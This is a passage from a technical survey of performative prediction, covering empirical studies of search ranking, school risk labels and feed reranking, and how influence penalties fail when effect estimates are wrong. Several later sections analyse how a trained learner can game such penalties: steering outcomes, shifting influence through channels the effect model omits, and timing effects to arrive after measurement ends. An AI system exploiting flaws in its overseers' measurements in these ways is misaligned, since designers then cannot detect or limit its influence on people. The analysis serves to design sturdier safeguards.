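Most of the experiments described so far used simulated people whose responses the researchers specified. A few studies have measured how real people respond to a deployed system. These studies usually compare the current system with a slightly altered version, because it is hard to find similar people who do not use the system. An influence penalty often requires a comparison between the current system and no system, so even a large and careful study can measure the wrong effect for that purpose.

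### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a platform can change people's data. Let z(u) be person u's data under the current system, and let z_f(u) be the data that would arise if the platform took action f, such as deploying a new ranking model. For a set F of possible actions, the platform's performative power is

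P = max over f in F of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here dist measures the distance between data points. Whoever applies the definition must choose the people, the data, the distance and the set of actions. For a video site, the data could be the hours each viewer spends on radical content, or the features of each creator's videos. An investigator can get a lower bound on P by measuring the effect of any one action in F, without knowing the platform's aims or competitors. Hardt and colleagues intended the measure for competition authorities, who often struggle to define the market a digital platform belongs to.

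Low performative power P limits a platform's incentive to influence people. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in the data, a platform that treats its current data as fixed misjudges the performative risk of any model in F by at most LP. By the same argument as for plug-in optimization, the model it chooses has an excess risk of at most 2LP, so steering people could not lower its risk by more than that.

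However, high performative power does not imply a strong incentive to use it. The coin forecaster that publishes 0.625 could lower the chance of heads by 12.5 percentage points by publishing zero instead, but the best change of forecast lowers its expected loss by only 0.001.

Performative power also depends heavily on which forecasts F allows. If F allows only forecasts between 0.6 and 0.65, performative power falls to half a percentage point, even though the current forecast still makes heads 12.5 points more likely than no forecast would. This is because performative power measures how far a platform could move people from where they are now, rather than from the baseline that an influence penalty uses.

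### Moving a result down the page

Hardt and colleagues derived a lower bound for search advertising from estimates that Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam published in 2015. An ad got 0.0048 more clicks per showing in the top slot than in the second, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of 0.0233.

A search engine could swap the top two ads on every page at once. If the ads one person sees do not affect what anyone else clicks, the possibility of this swap means the search engine's performative power is at least 0.0048. The bound is conservative because individual changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average click rate but not in performative power.

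This is the effect of one output on one click. It could be used to set a counterfactual target, with the second slot as the baseline. If the average effect applies to an ad that gets 300 clicks per 10,000 showings in the top slot, its target would be 252. Narayanan and Kalyanam used a discontinuity design, which relies on cases near a cut-off, so their estimate may not apply to an ad that won the top slot easily.

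In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the effect of position on ordinary search results without the search engines' cooperation. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that chose a page layout at random for each search on Google or Bing. The extension swapped two results, hid ads or shopping boxes, or left the page alone. It recorded about 57,000 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers kept 45,625 of them, discarding each person's first four days, when people might have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. About 99% of the clicks were on Google.

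| Change | Fall in the demoted result's share of clicks | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Google, first result swapped with second | 19 points (from 43% to 24%) | 44% |
| Google, first result swapped with third | 27 points | 63% |
| Google, second result swapped with third | 6 points | 39% |
| Bing, first result swapped with second | 26 points | 53% |

The Bing estimate is much less precise because it is based on about 1% of the clicks. Adding the ads and boxes and moving the first result down one place together cut that result's clicks by 66% on Google searches that normally show a shopping box.

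In every arrangement Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested, the result shown first got the most clicks on average. If a ranker put the most-clicked result first, clicks would therefore confirm its order, whichever of these orders it started with. They describe all of these rankings as close to performatively stable. Google's order also reflected relevance, since the result Google ranked first got more clicks in the top position than other results did there. The random swaps made it possible to separate relevance from position, which a log of Google's usual pages could not do.

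The design assumes that seeing an altered page does not change how a person responds to later searches. So although the study ran for five months, it measured the effect of an altered page only on the search where it appeared. To make the assumption plausible, the researchers kept the changes small, and feedback from an initial test gave no sign that people noticed them. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of a European Commission investigation of Google, ended after one week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

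That investigation led to a €2.42 billion fine in 2017 for favoring Google's own shopping service in search results. To show how an authority could use their results, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a rival site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, with 70% of those Google referrals coming while it ranks first or second. They assume an average loss of 53% in those positions, based on the 66% figure. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. Only the 66% was measured in the experiment, and only on searches that show a shopping box, which were 3.2% of the total.

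A penalty on changes in clicks could use these estimates, because they compare several candidate rankings with the current one. The designer would still have to choose a baseline order, such as a random one, since a page must show its results in some order. A penalty on changes in what people want to read would need data on their later behavior, and the experiment assumes that the swaps do not affect that behavior.

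### Risk labels in Wisconsin schools

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools predictions of which middle-school students were likely to graduate from high school on time. The system labeled each student as low, moderate or high risk, and the department recommended that schools help high-risk students first. If that help worked, it would make the high-risk predictions less likely to come true. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 eighth graders from four cohorts in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

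Comparing students just above and just below a cut-off gives an estimate of how a risk label affects graduation. Changing a student's label from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and changing it from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have helped, but neither estimate rules out no effect. Treating the raw gap in graduation rates as the effect of the label would instead suggest enormous harm, because nearly 97% of students with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with under 70% of those with a high-risk label.

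The intervals are wide because few students were near a cut-off. Only 1,888 contributed to the estimate of 4.8 points. A study would need about four times as many students, or roughly sixteen cohorts, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but the state used the system for only eleven years.

This uncertainty would carry over to any attempt to remove the labels' influence using the estimate. If 80% of the high-risk students near the cut-off graduate, the counterfactual target, meaning their graduation rate had they been labelled moderate-risk, is 75.2%, with an interval from 68.4% to 82%. A penalty on the squared effect would be 0.0023, and sampling error alone would produce about half of that on average.

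The estimate applies to students near the cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, and covers the four years from eighth grade to graduation. It measures the effect of a label, not of the whole system, because students on both sides of the cut-off went to schools that used the predictions. The comparison therefore misses any benefit they shared, for instance if the system led teachers to watch attendance more closely.

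A trial that assigns whole schools at random can measure the effect of a system. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 U.S. Department of Education trial in which about half of 73 schools adopted an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the researchers found no effect on other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades. One year is too short to show the full effect on graduation.

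The baseline could be a simpler system rather than no system. Perdomo and colleagues argue that a rule using only information about schools and districts would have directed help just as effectively as the individual scores. If they are right, the scores have no overall effect on graduation compared with that rule, even if the labels help students compared with no labels.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. Researchers therefore cannot estimate the scores' effect by tracking the actions taken in response, as the hospital in an earlier section could.

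The labels also took years to reach the training data. The department trained each model on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation outcomes, so the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 learned from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The oldest of these cohorts left eighth grade without labels, while the later ones received them, so the model learned from a mixture of uninfluenced and influenced students. The full effect of any change in the labels could take several more years to appear in retrained models.

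### Reranking a social media feed

A system can also change people's views, which clicks and graduation rates do not measure. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues measured such a change on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer before the 2024 U.S. election (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model to detect political posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. One experiment moved these posts far down the feed, and a parallel experiment added more of them from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, which saw the feed as X had ranked it.

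The study ran for three days without changes and seven days with them, and 1,256 people completed it. The researchers then asked participants to rate how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between the parties.

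The extension also changed how angry and sad people said they felt while scrolling, but the survey they answered the day after the treatment ended found no significant effect on emotions. The change in warmth did appear in that survey, but the survey cannot show how long the change lasted after that.

Political attitudes are the kind of state that Farquhar and colleagues wanted to protect, so this study comes closer than the others to what an influence penalty would need. But the baseline is again missing, because both experiments compared an altered feed with X's usual feed. They do not show whether X's ranking makes people more hostile than they would be without it. Piccardi and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 U.S. election that compared the usual ranking with a chronological feed and found no evidence of an effect on polarization. A ranking rule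 that targets hostile posts can therefore change people's views even if replacing the usual ranking with chronological order does not.

The two experiments on X also show how hard it would be to predict the effect of a new ranking. Removing 91% of the hostile posts people would have seen produced a shift of about 2 degrees, and so did adding 23%. Per post, the estimated effect of adding was more than four times the effect of removing. People may respond more strongly to extra hostile posts, or the added posts may have differed from the removed ones. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that the effect per post could be the same in both experiments. A response model fitted to one experiment could therefore be accurate for the other or wrong by a factor of four.

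Neither experiment had a significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. A platform that trained on engagement and estimated its influence from the same records could therefore have missed the change in people's views. Engagement may still have changed. People shown extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

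The average shift could also hide large changes in a few people, which a penalty on squared changes would weight heavily. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups they had planned to compare, such as Democrats and Republicans, but people within each group may still have responded differently. Participants were a tiny share of X's users, so the experiments do not capture spillovers, such as politicians writing fewer hostile posts once those posts reach fewer people.

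### From the people in a study to everyone else

None of these studies used a random sample of everyone the system affects, so other people might respond differently. In the search study, the researchers recruited people they trusted, in person or by email. The feed study included only Americans who identified with one of the two main parties, saw enough political posts and agreed to use X in a web browser. There is some evidence that the search result holds for other people, because the European Commission's decision in the Google case reported a similar effect among British users when a result moved down two places.

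A sample can mislead even if it starts out as a random draw from the population. Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a company that tests a routing app on selected drivers in San Francisco, retrains it as they respond, and then releases it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers and everyone else respond in opposite ways.

In the coin example, suppose a test audience responds with μ = 0.2 and the wider population with μ = −0.2. Retraining on the test audience leads to a forecast of 0.625, which matches the 62.5% of heads in the test. After release to the wider population, heads come up 37.5% of the time, and the expected loss rises from 0.234 to 0.297. If the forecaster then tries to remove the forecast's influence by subtracting the 12.5 points measured in the test, the counterfactual target comes out as 25% instead of 50%.

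Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how much worse a model can do in the population than in the sample. They assume a strongly convex loss and a bound on how sensitive the data are to the model, but not that the data respond in any particular way. The limits get looser as the share of people in the sample whose data change after deployment grows. If that share stays the same, a larger sample does not remove this looseness.

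Rodemann and colleagues use German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, only as an illustration. Within two weeks, the records of 1,816 of them, or 3%, had changed in some way. For a model retrained on the changed records, the loss in the population could exceed the loss in the sample by up to 0.3, with 95% confidence. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.3, and the changed records account for the rest. This limit is not very informative, since a forecast of 50% for everyone has a loss of only 0.69 on the same scale. The 3% is also not a measured performative effect, because a record may change for reasons unrelated to any prediction.

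In a second illustration, Rodemann and colleagues simulated a job center that trains the people with the highest predicted risk of staying unemployed. They assumed that everyone who received training found work, and varied the share trained from 1% to 50%. As the center trained more people, its records supported weaker guarantees about the model's accuracy elsewhere. They call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

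The trade-off concerns what can be learned from a changed sample about people outside it, so it does not contradict the earlier result that larger random variation in a model's outputs gives a more precise estimate of how people respond to them. A developer could reduce the trade-off by keeping a random group of people who never receive the outputs. Their data would provide both a baseline and unchanged training records, unless the model's effects on other people spill over to them.

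Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the first model, trained before any deployment, on new people because their guarantee is tightest for that model. The later samples are still useful for estimating what share of the population will respond. If 3% of 60,147 people respond in one round, that share is below about 3.1% with 95% confidence, provided the sample is a random draw. Pooling several rounds can tighten the estimate, but if the same people respond every time, the later rounds add little evidence about anyone else.

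## What a wrong estimate does to the learner's incentives

Even careful studies of deployed systems leave wide margins of error, and a designer who wants to remove a model's influence may have no better estimate. How much an error matters depends on how the designer uses the estimate in the training objective. If the designer subtracts the estimated effect from the observed outcomes, the learner can still improve its score by changing those outcomes. The learner gains nothing by changing them if the designer imputes a fixed target instead, even when that target is wrong.

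### Subtracting an estimated effect

Suppose again that the chance of heads is 0.5 + μθ, with μ = 0.2. The designer estimates the slope as m and scores each forecast θ against the corrected outcome z − mθ. The learner chooses the forecast with the lowest expected squared error after deployment, counting its effect on the coin. That error is the variance of the flips plus the squared gap between the average corrected outcome and the forecast:

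E[(z − mθ − θ)²] = (0.25 − 0.04θ²) + (0.5 − (0.8 + m)θ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = (0.8 + m) / (2[(0.8 + m)² − 0.04])

For comparison, a learner that simply retrains on the corrected outcomes, ignoring its effect on them, settles at 0.5/(0.8 + m).

| Estimated slope m | Forecast that minimizes the error | Resulting chance of heads | Forecast from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 63.3% | 0.625 |
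| 0.1 | 0.584 | 61.7% | 0.556 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.521 | 60.4% | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.470 | 59.4% | 0.455 |

With the correct slope, the corrected outcomes average 0.5 whatever the forecast, so retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5. The error-minimizing learner still publishes 0.521, because a higher forecast still reduces the variance of the flips, and the correction changes their average but not their variance. At the retrained forecast, the second term of the gradient, −0.08θ, is −0.05 with no correction and −0.04 with the correct one, so subtracting the right effect removes only a fifth of the incentive to influence outcomes.

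When the learner overestimates the slope, its forecast falls below 0.5, but the learner still has an incentive to exaggerate. At m = 0.3 it publishes 0.470, while its corrected outcomes would support only 0.455.

The designer could also correct for the variance by adding m²θ², the estimated reduction in variance, to the loss. With the correct slope, the learner then publishes 0.5. With an underestimate of m = 0.1, it publishes 0.577, above the 0.556 from retraining, so it still has some incentive to exaggerate. With an overestimate of m = 0.3, it publishes 0.437, below the 0.455 from retraining, because the correction creates an incentive to understate.

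### Imputing a fixed target

If the designer sets the target at 0.45 and ignores the flips, the loss is (0.45 − θ)², so the learner publishes 0.45. Heads then come up 59% of the time. The forecast is five percentage points below the correct counterfactual target and 14 points below the actual chance of heads. But the learner has no incentive to steer the flips, because they no longer enter the loss, as Farquhar and colleagues argued for inaccurate baselines.

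The protection depends on keeping the target fixed. The designer might have calculated 0.45 by using an overestimated slope of 0.28 on a log in which every forecast was 0.625 and heads came up 62.5% of the time. If the designer repeats the calculation after each deployment, the next target is 0.59 − 0.28 × 0.45 = 0.464, and later targets settle at about 0.463. Repeating the calculation lets the learner's forecasts affect its future targets. A learner scored on one round at a time still has no reason to exploit this, but a training process that compares learners over several rounds could favor those that do.

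### Bad news that makes itself true

An effect estimate can also make steering worse if the learner uses it to minimize performative risk. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study a learner that has only records from before deployment and a rule for how its predictions will change outcomes. If a person's original chance of a positive outcome is P, the rule changes it to a₁P + a₂ after a positive prediction and a₃P + a₄ after a negative one. They show how to use those four numbers and the old records to get an unbiased estimate of any classifier's performative risk. They also prove that every class of classifiers learnable in the ordinary setting remains learnable under this kind of response.

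One of their examples is a patient whose disease becomes more likely to progress after a pessimistic prognosis. The chance rises from P to (1 − a)P + a, while an optimistic prognosis has no effect. A pessimistic prognosis is therefore wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − P), and an optimistic one with probability P. To make the fewest errors, the classifier should give bad news to everyone for whom

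P > (1 − a)/(2 − a)

Without the effect, the cut-off for giving bad news is a 50% chance of progression. With a = 0.2 it is 44.4%, so a patient with a 45% chance receives bad news. The news raises that chance by 11 percentage points, to 56%, which makes the classifier one point more accurate for this patient than if it had given good news.

If the designer overestimates a as 0.3, the cut-off falls to 41.2%. A patient with a 42% chance then gets bad news too, which raises the chance to 53.6%. The classifier is also wrong about this patient more often than if it had given good news. Kirev and colleagues extend their analysis to effects known only within intervals, where an error of the order of the intervals' width remains however many records the learner has. Their result limits the loss of accuracy but not the harm to patients.

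### Penalizing shifts in preferences

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used a simulated recommender to test an influence penalty that relied on a learned effect model. Preferences and items were directions on a circle, and users engaged more with items closer to their preferences. Users shifted towards preferences that suited the content they expected to see, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. They started with preferences near 130°, but their choices were less random when their preferences were near 80° and especially near 270°. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by moving them there, so, as with the coin, the learner gained by making its data more predictable.

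The researchers generated 10,000 user histories of ten steps each, using 7,500 to train a neural network and 2,500 to check it. The histories recorded what users saw and chose, but not their preferences. The network estimated each user's preferences from past recommendations and choices, and an assumed choice rule converted those preferences into probabilities for the next choice. The researchers trained the network to assign high probability to the choices users actually made. To simulate a new recommender, they drew one of its recommendations, drew a choice using the predicted probabilities, added both to the user's history and repeated the process.

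Carroll and colleagues then chose two "safe shifts" as baselines: no change from a user's initial preferences, and the change that a random recommender would produce. Further networks estimated initial preferences from later choices and predicted how the same user would have developed under random recommendations. The penalized objective added three engagement scores for the same chosen items with equal weight, one under the user's actual preferences and one under each set of baseline preferences. A recommender that changed people's tastes and then catered to the new ones would score badly under the old ones.

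The table shows results for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term scores. Some trained directly on the simulated users, and others on the network's imitation of them. The true scores use the simulated users' actual preferences.

| Training | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommender | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
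| Simulated users, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Simulated users, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned model, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned model, penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one in both comparisons, as the true scores did, so its estimates were good enough for a designer who only has to choose between these recommenders. Training on the learned model also produced a penalized recommender nearly as good as the one trained on the simulated users.

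The learned model's estimates were much less accurate as measurements of influence. For the unpenalized recommender trained on the simulated users, true engagement was 8.58 higher under actual preferences than under the random-recommender baseline. The learned model estimated this difference as 3.53, or 41% of its true size. For the penalized recommender, the true difference was 0.71 and the estimate was 1.54. The learned model therefore made the two recommenders look more alike than they were. It understated the penalized recommender's advantage in total score by more than a third, but the true advantage was so large that the ranking was still correct.

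The penalty also turned into a bonus, a problem that better estimates would not remove. The penalized recommender's items would have scored 6.21 under users' initial preferences but scored 5.28 under their actual preferences, so the term meant to penalize departures from initial preferences instead added 0.93. A learner can increase this bonus by showing people whose tastes have changed the items they used to like.

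The assumed choice rule could also be a source of error. Carroll and colleagues found that a somewhat wrong rule did little damage, but a worse one did more. The rule's errors were visible in its predictions of choices, which a designer could check against real data. But different preferences can produce the same choices, so accurate predictions do not guarantee that the estimated preferences are right. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) notes that existing methods work only when the assumed rule matches real behavior, and presents a method that learns the rule and the preferences together. This relaxes one assumption behind the 2022 penalty, but a designer would still need to estimate how recommendations *change* preferences.

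The researchers designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to change preferences, and they caution that real users are likely to change in more complex ways than the simulated ones. The results therefore show that a penalty can work with an inaccurate effect model, but they do not show that it would work on a real platform.

### Channels that the effect model omits

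A penalty on influence covers only the kinds of influence that the effect model includes. Lin and Zrnic give an example in which several of a predictor's parameters shift the data, but the fitted model omits one. If the developer varies the parameters independently during exploration, least squares still estimates the effects of the other parameters correctly. The misspecification is at most the size of the omitted effect times the omitted parameter's largest possible value. This adds a bounded error if the developer is minimizing performative risk, but if the developer is penalizing influence, the learner can shift the data through the omitted parameter without being penalized.

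For example, suppose that a recommender can influence users through its ranking, r, and its notifications, n. Let its engagement, net of costs, be

r + n − ½(r² + rn + n²)

Without a penalty, the recommender chooses 0.667 for both r and n. The designer then subtracts a penalty of ½r², because the effect model includes only ranking. The recommender reduces r to 0.286 but raises n to 0.857, since annoying users less through one channel increases the gain from using the other. The measured influence falls by 57%, but the total, r + n, falls by only 14%. Even an unlimited penalty on ranking would reduce the total by only 25%, because the recommender would still set n to 1.

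If ranking and notifications always changed together during exploration, the fitted effect of ranking would include the effect of notifications. The effect model would then predict the total influence correctly for every policy in the data. But once training started, the learner could change the two separately, and the penalty would again apply only to ranking.

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, show how a standard estimation method can omit channels by default. They used a credit dataset with nine features and simulated deploying three models. One had no weights, one had weight only on the first feature, and one only on the second. These deployments show how people respond to weights on the first two features, but not the other seven. The usual least-squares solution sets the unknown effects to zero. A designer who used this estimate in an influence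 penalty would treat these untested effects as absent, even though they are where the learner would have the most freedom to exploit its influence.

### Charging for improvement

A penalty can also discourage influence that the designer wants. The hospital alarm discussed earlier reduced deaths in one group of patients from 34% to 16%. If the penalty were the squared effect, it would be 0.0324 for this 18-point reduction, the same as for an alarm that raised deaths to 52%. If the designer overestimated the reduction as 24 percentage points, the penalty would rise to 0.0576, and the learner would have a stronger incentive not to sound the alarm.

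Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so their penalty will sometimes discourage harmless recommendations. For example, someone who discovers a love of chess through a recommender has departed from both of the baselines the penalty uses.

The designer could penalize the learner only for harmful effects, but would then have to decide which effects are harmful. This is easy for deaths but much harder for political beliefs. The designer would also have to estimate the direction of the effect, which even a large study may not establish, as with Wisconsin's high-risk label.

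### Choosing policies that look harmless

Even if the estimate for each policy is right on average, the estimate for the policy that training selects may be too favorable. Suppose a designer compares 100 recommenders that all have a true harm of 1.0, using unbiased estimates whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the designer picks the recommender with the lowest estimated harm, that estimate will average about 0.25. With only ten candidates, it would average about 0.54. In both cases, the chosen recommender is as harmful as the others and was selected because of the error in its estimate.

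Training can search through far more than 100 policies. Similar policies tend to have similar errors, so the problem need not grow as fast as the number of candidates. But the errors may be largest for unusual policies, because the effect model has few records of them. An optimizer will not systematically avoid those policies unless the objective accounts for the uncertainty.

Carroll and colleagues' results show little sign of this kind of exploitation. The penalized recommender trained on the learned model had an estimated score of 15.15 and a true score of 15.52, so the estimate was slightly low. The estimated total for the unpenalized recommender trained the same way was 3.81 too high, but that recommender had not trained on the baseline scores, so training could not have taught it to exploit errors in them. Its estimated engagement, which it was trained to maximize, was nearly correct.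 However, each recommender could choose among only six kinds of recommendation. A system with millions of possible pages would have much more opportunity to exploit the learned model's mistakes.

### Small updates

Changing a model gradually, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise, can limit this problem because it keeps the learner near policies on which the designer has data. In the coin example, suppose the designer estimates the slope as 0.1 when it is 0.2. Increasing the forecast by 0.05 then raises the chance of heads by one percentage point instead of the predicted half point. That error is small, and the designer has a chance to notice it before the next update.

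If nobody checks, the errors accumulate. An incentive to exaggerate pushes in the same direction at each step, so limiting the step size slows the movement but doesn't reverse it.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

A designer who is unsure of the slope can use a range. Suppose the designer adds the penalty 10(mθ)² to the loss on the actual flips, where the true slope is 0.2 and m is the estimate. The learner then publishes

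θ = 0.4 / (0.6 + 10m²)

With the correct slope, the learner publishes 0.4, as before. If m is 0.1, the penalty is a quarter of its proper size, and the learner publishes 0.571. If m is 0.3, it publishes 0.267. A designer who knows only that the slope is between 0.1 and 0.3 can use 0.3 to ensure the penalty is never too small, but this makes the forecast less accurate. With a true slope of 0.2, the forecast of 0.267 is 29 percentage points below the actual chance of heads.

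This kind of caution does not work for subtraction, because neither end of the range is safe. Too small an m leaves the target too high, and too large an m makes it too low. An imputed target handles the uncertainty better. In the log with forecasts of 0.625 and 62.5% heads, slopes from 0.1 to 0.3 imply that the chance of heads without a forecast is between 43.75% and 56.25%. A fixed target at the midpoint, 50%, is at most 6.25 points off and creates no incentive to steer.

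The designer can also ask how wrong an estimate would have to be to change a conclusion. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds on an algorithm's performance when unrecorded factors may have affected the past decisions in its data. Researchers can then calculate the "breakdown" level of confounding, at which a conclusion would change, and judge whether it is plausible. The same reasoning applies to a limit on influence. If the designer allows the forecast to change the chance of heads by at most ten points, a forecast of 0.4 is acceptable unless the slope exceeds 0.25. Judging whether a slope above 0.25 is plausible may be easier than estimating the slope exactly.

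These methods become less useful as the bounds widen. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) considers predictions that are often accurate in practice but have formal guarantees so weak that planning for the worst case would be useless. It aims for decisions that perform well when the prediction is accurate and degrade gradually, relative to a suitable benchmark, when it is not. This would suit many effect models, because a designer may have good reason to trust a model near past deployments but no useful guarantee elsewhere. However, a decision that usually works well is a weaker safeguard against a learner that actively searches for cases where it works badly.

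### Planning for the worst distribution map

Xue and Sun apply worst-case analysis to the whole distribution map. They start with the designer's best guess at the map and consider every alternative that stays within a chosen distance of it for each model. A model's distributionally robust performative risk is its highest expected loss under any of these maps. The designer picks the model with the lowest robust risk. If the true map is among the alternatives, a model's true performative risk cannot exceed its robust risk.

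If distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, the designer can find the worst case by giving exponentially more weight to data points with higher losses. The designer can therefore reuse existing methods for minimizing performative risk, alternating between updating the model and the strength of the weighting.

In a 2024 experiment, Xue and Sun simulated loan applicants who could change three of their nine features and a designer who misjudged how easily they could do so. The robust method could lower the worst-case risk most when the designer's error could be large. In another version of the example, with seven omitted features, the robust method did worse than the ordinary one when those features had no effect, but had some advantage in the worst case when their effects could be moderate or large.

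If the allowed distance is too small, it may exclude the true map, and if it is too large, the chosen model may be needlessly cautious. Xue and Sun suggest setting the distance to cover a list of plausible maps, or testing several distances on a small sample from the new deployment. The list protects against an omitted channel only if the designer thinks to include a map that contains it, and the sample must have variation in that channel to reveal it.

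A larger difficulty for someone trying to limit influence is that the method protects against high loss rather than influence. In a simplified version, the chance of heads may be up to five percentage points higher or lower than the designer's map predicts. For the usual coin, the robust forecast is 0.583 instead of 0.667, so the influence falls. If the chance of heads without a forecast is 30%, however, the robust forecast is 0.417 instead of 0.333, and the influence rises from 6.7 to 8.3 percentage points. In both cases the robust forecast moves towards 0.5, where errors in the map do not affect the expected loss. To protect people, the designer would have to include the influence in the worst-case objective, as in the example with the upper bound on the slope.

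*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) uses a different measure of distance, based on how far data points would have to move, and centres its alternative distributions on the data observed under the deployed model. It does this to account for the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it came from. It gives retraining algorithms that converge to robust versions of performatively stable points, and it bounds how far these points are from the performative optimum. The method makes retraining less sensitive to sampling error, but it does not show how the data would have looked without the model, so an error in the baseline remains.

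### Measuring again after deployment

The most direct check on an effect model is to deploy the chosen policy to some people and compare the predicted effect with the measured one. In the example with 100 recommenders, new, independent measurements of the selected one would average 1.0, showing that the estimate of 0.25 contained a favorable error. The designer has to use new data because the old data helped select the policy.

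The designer also needs a comparison group. Suppose the forecaster checks an estimated slope of 0.1 by publishing 0.5 on some occasions and nothing on others. The estimate implies an effect of 5 percentage points, but the true effect is 10. Detecting the discrepancy with 80% probability would take about 1,540 flips with the forecast and the same number without it. The check could take much longer for a rare outcome or a small effect.

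Repeated measurement helps more with estimating influence than with finding the performative optimum. For example, the curved coin from an earlier section has a 0.5 + 0.2θ + 0.1θ² chance of heads. A forecaster who knows the baseline fits a straight line, publishes the forecast that would be best if the line were correct, and refits the line to the new flips each time. The forecasts converge to about 0.825, although the true optimum is 1. The line gives the correct influence at 0.825 because the forecaster has measured it there. It is still wrong about other forecasts, so the forecaster sees no reason to move.

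Remeasuring influence can create an incentive to hide it if the learner benefits from a low estimate. Suppose the designer measures influence over ten periods and uses the result to set the next penalty. With the slow coin described earlier, 35% of the effect has yet to appear after ten periods. A training process that rewards low measured influence will favor policies whose effects arrive after the measurement ends. Keeping the penalty fixed during each training run prevents the learner from lowering it within that run, but such policies can still be selected between runs. To reduce that problem, the designer can vary the length of the measurement and keep following some of the comparison group after the next model is deployed.
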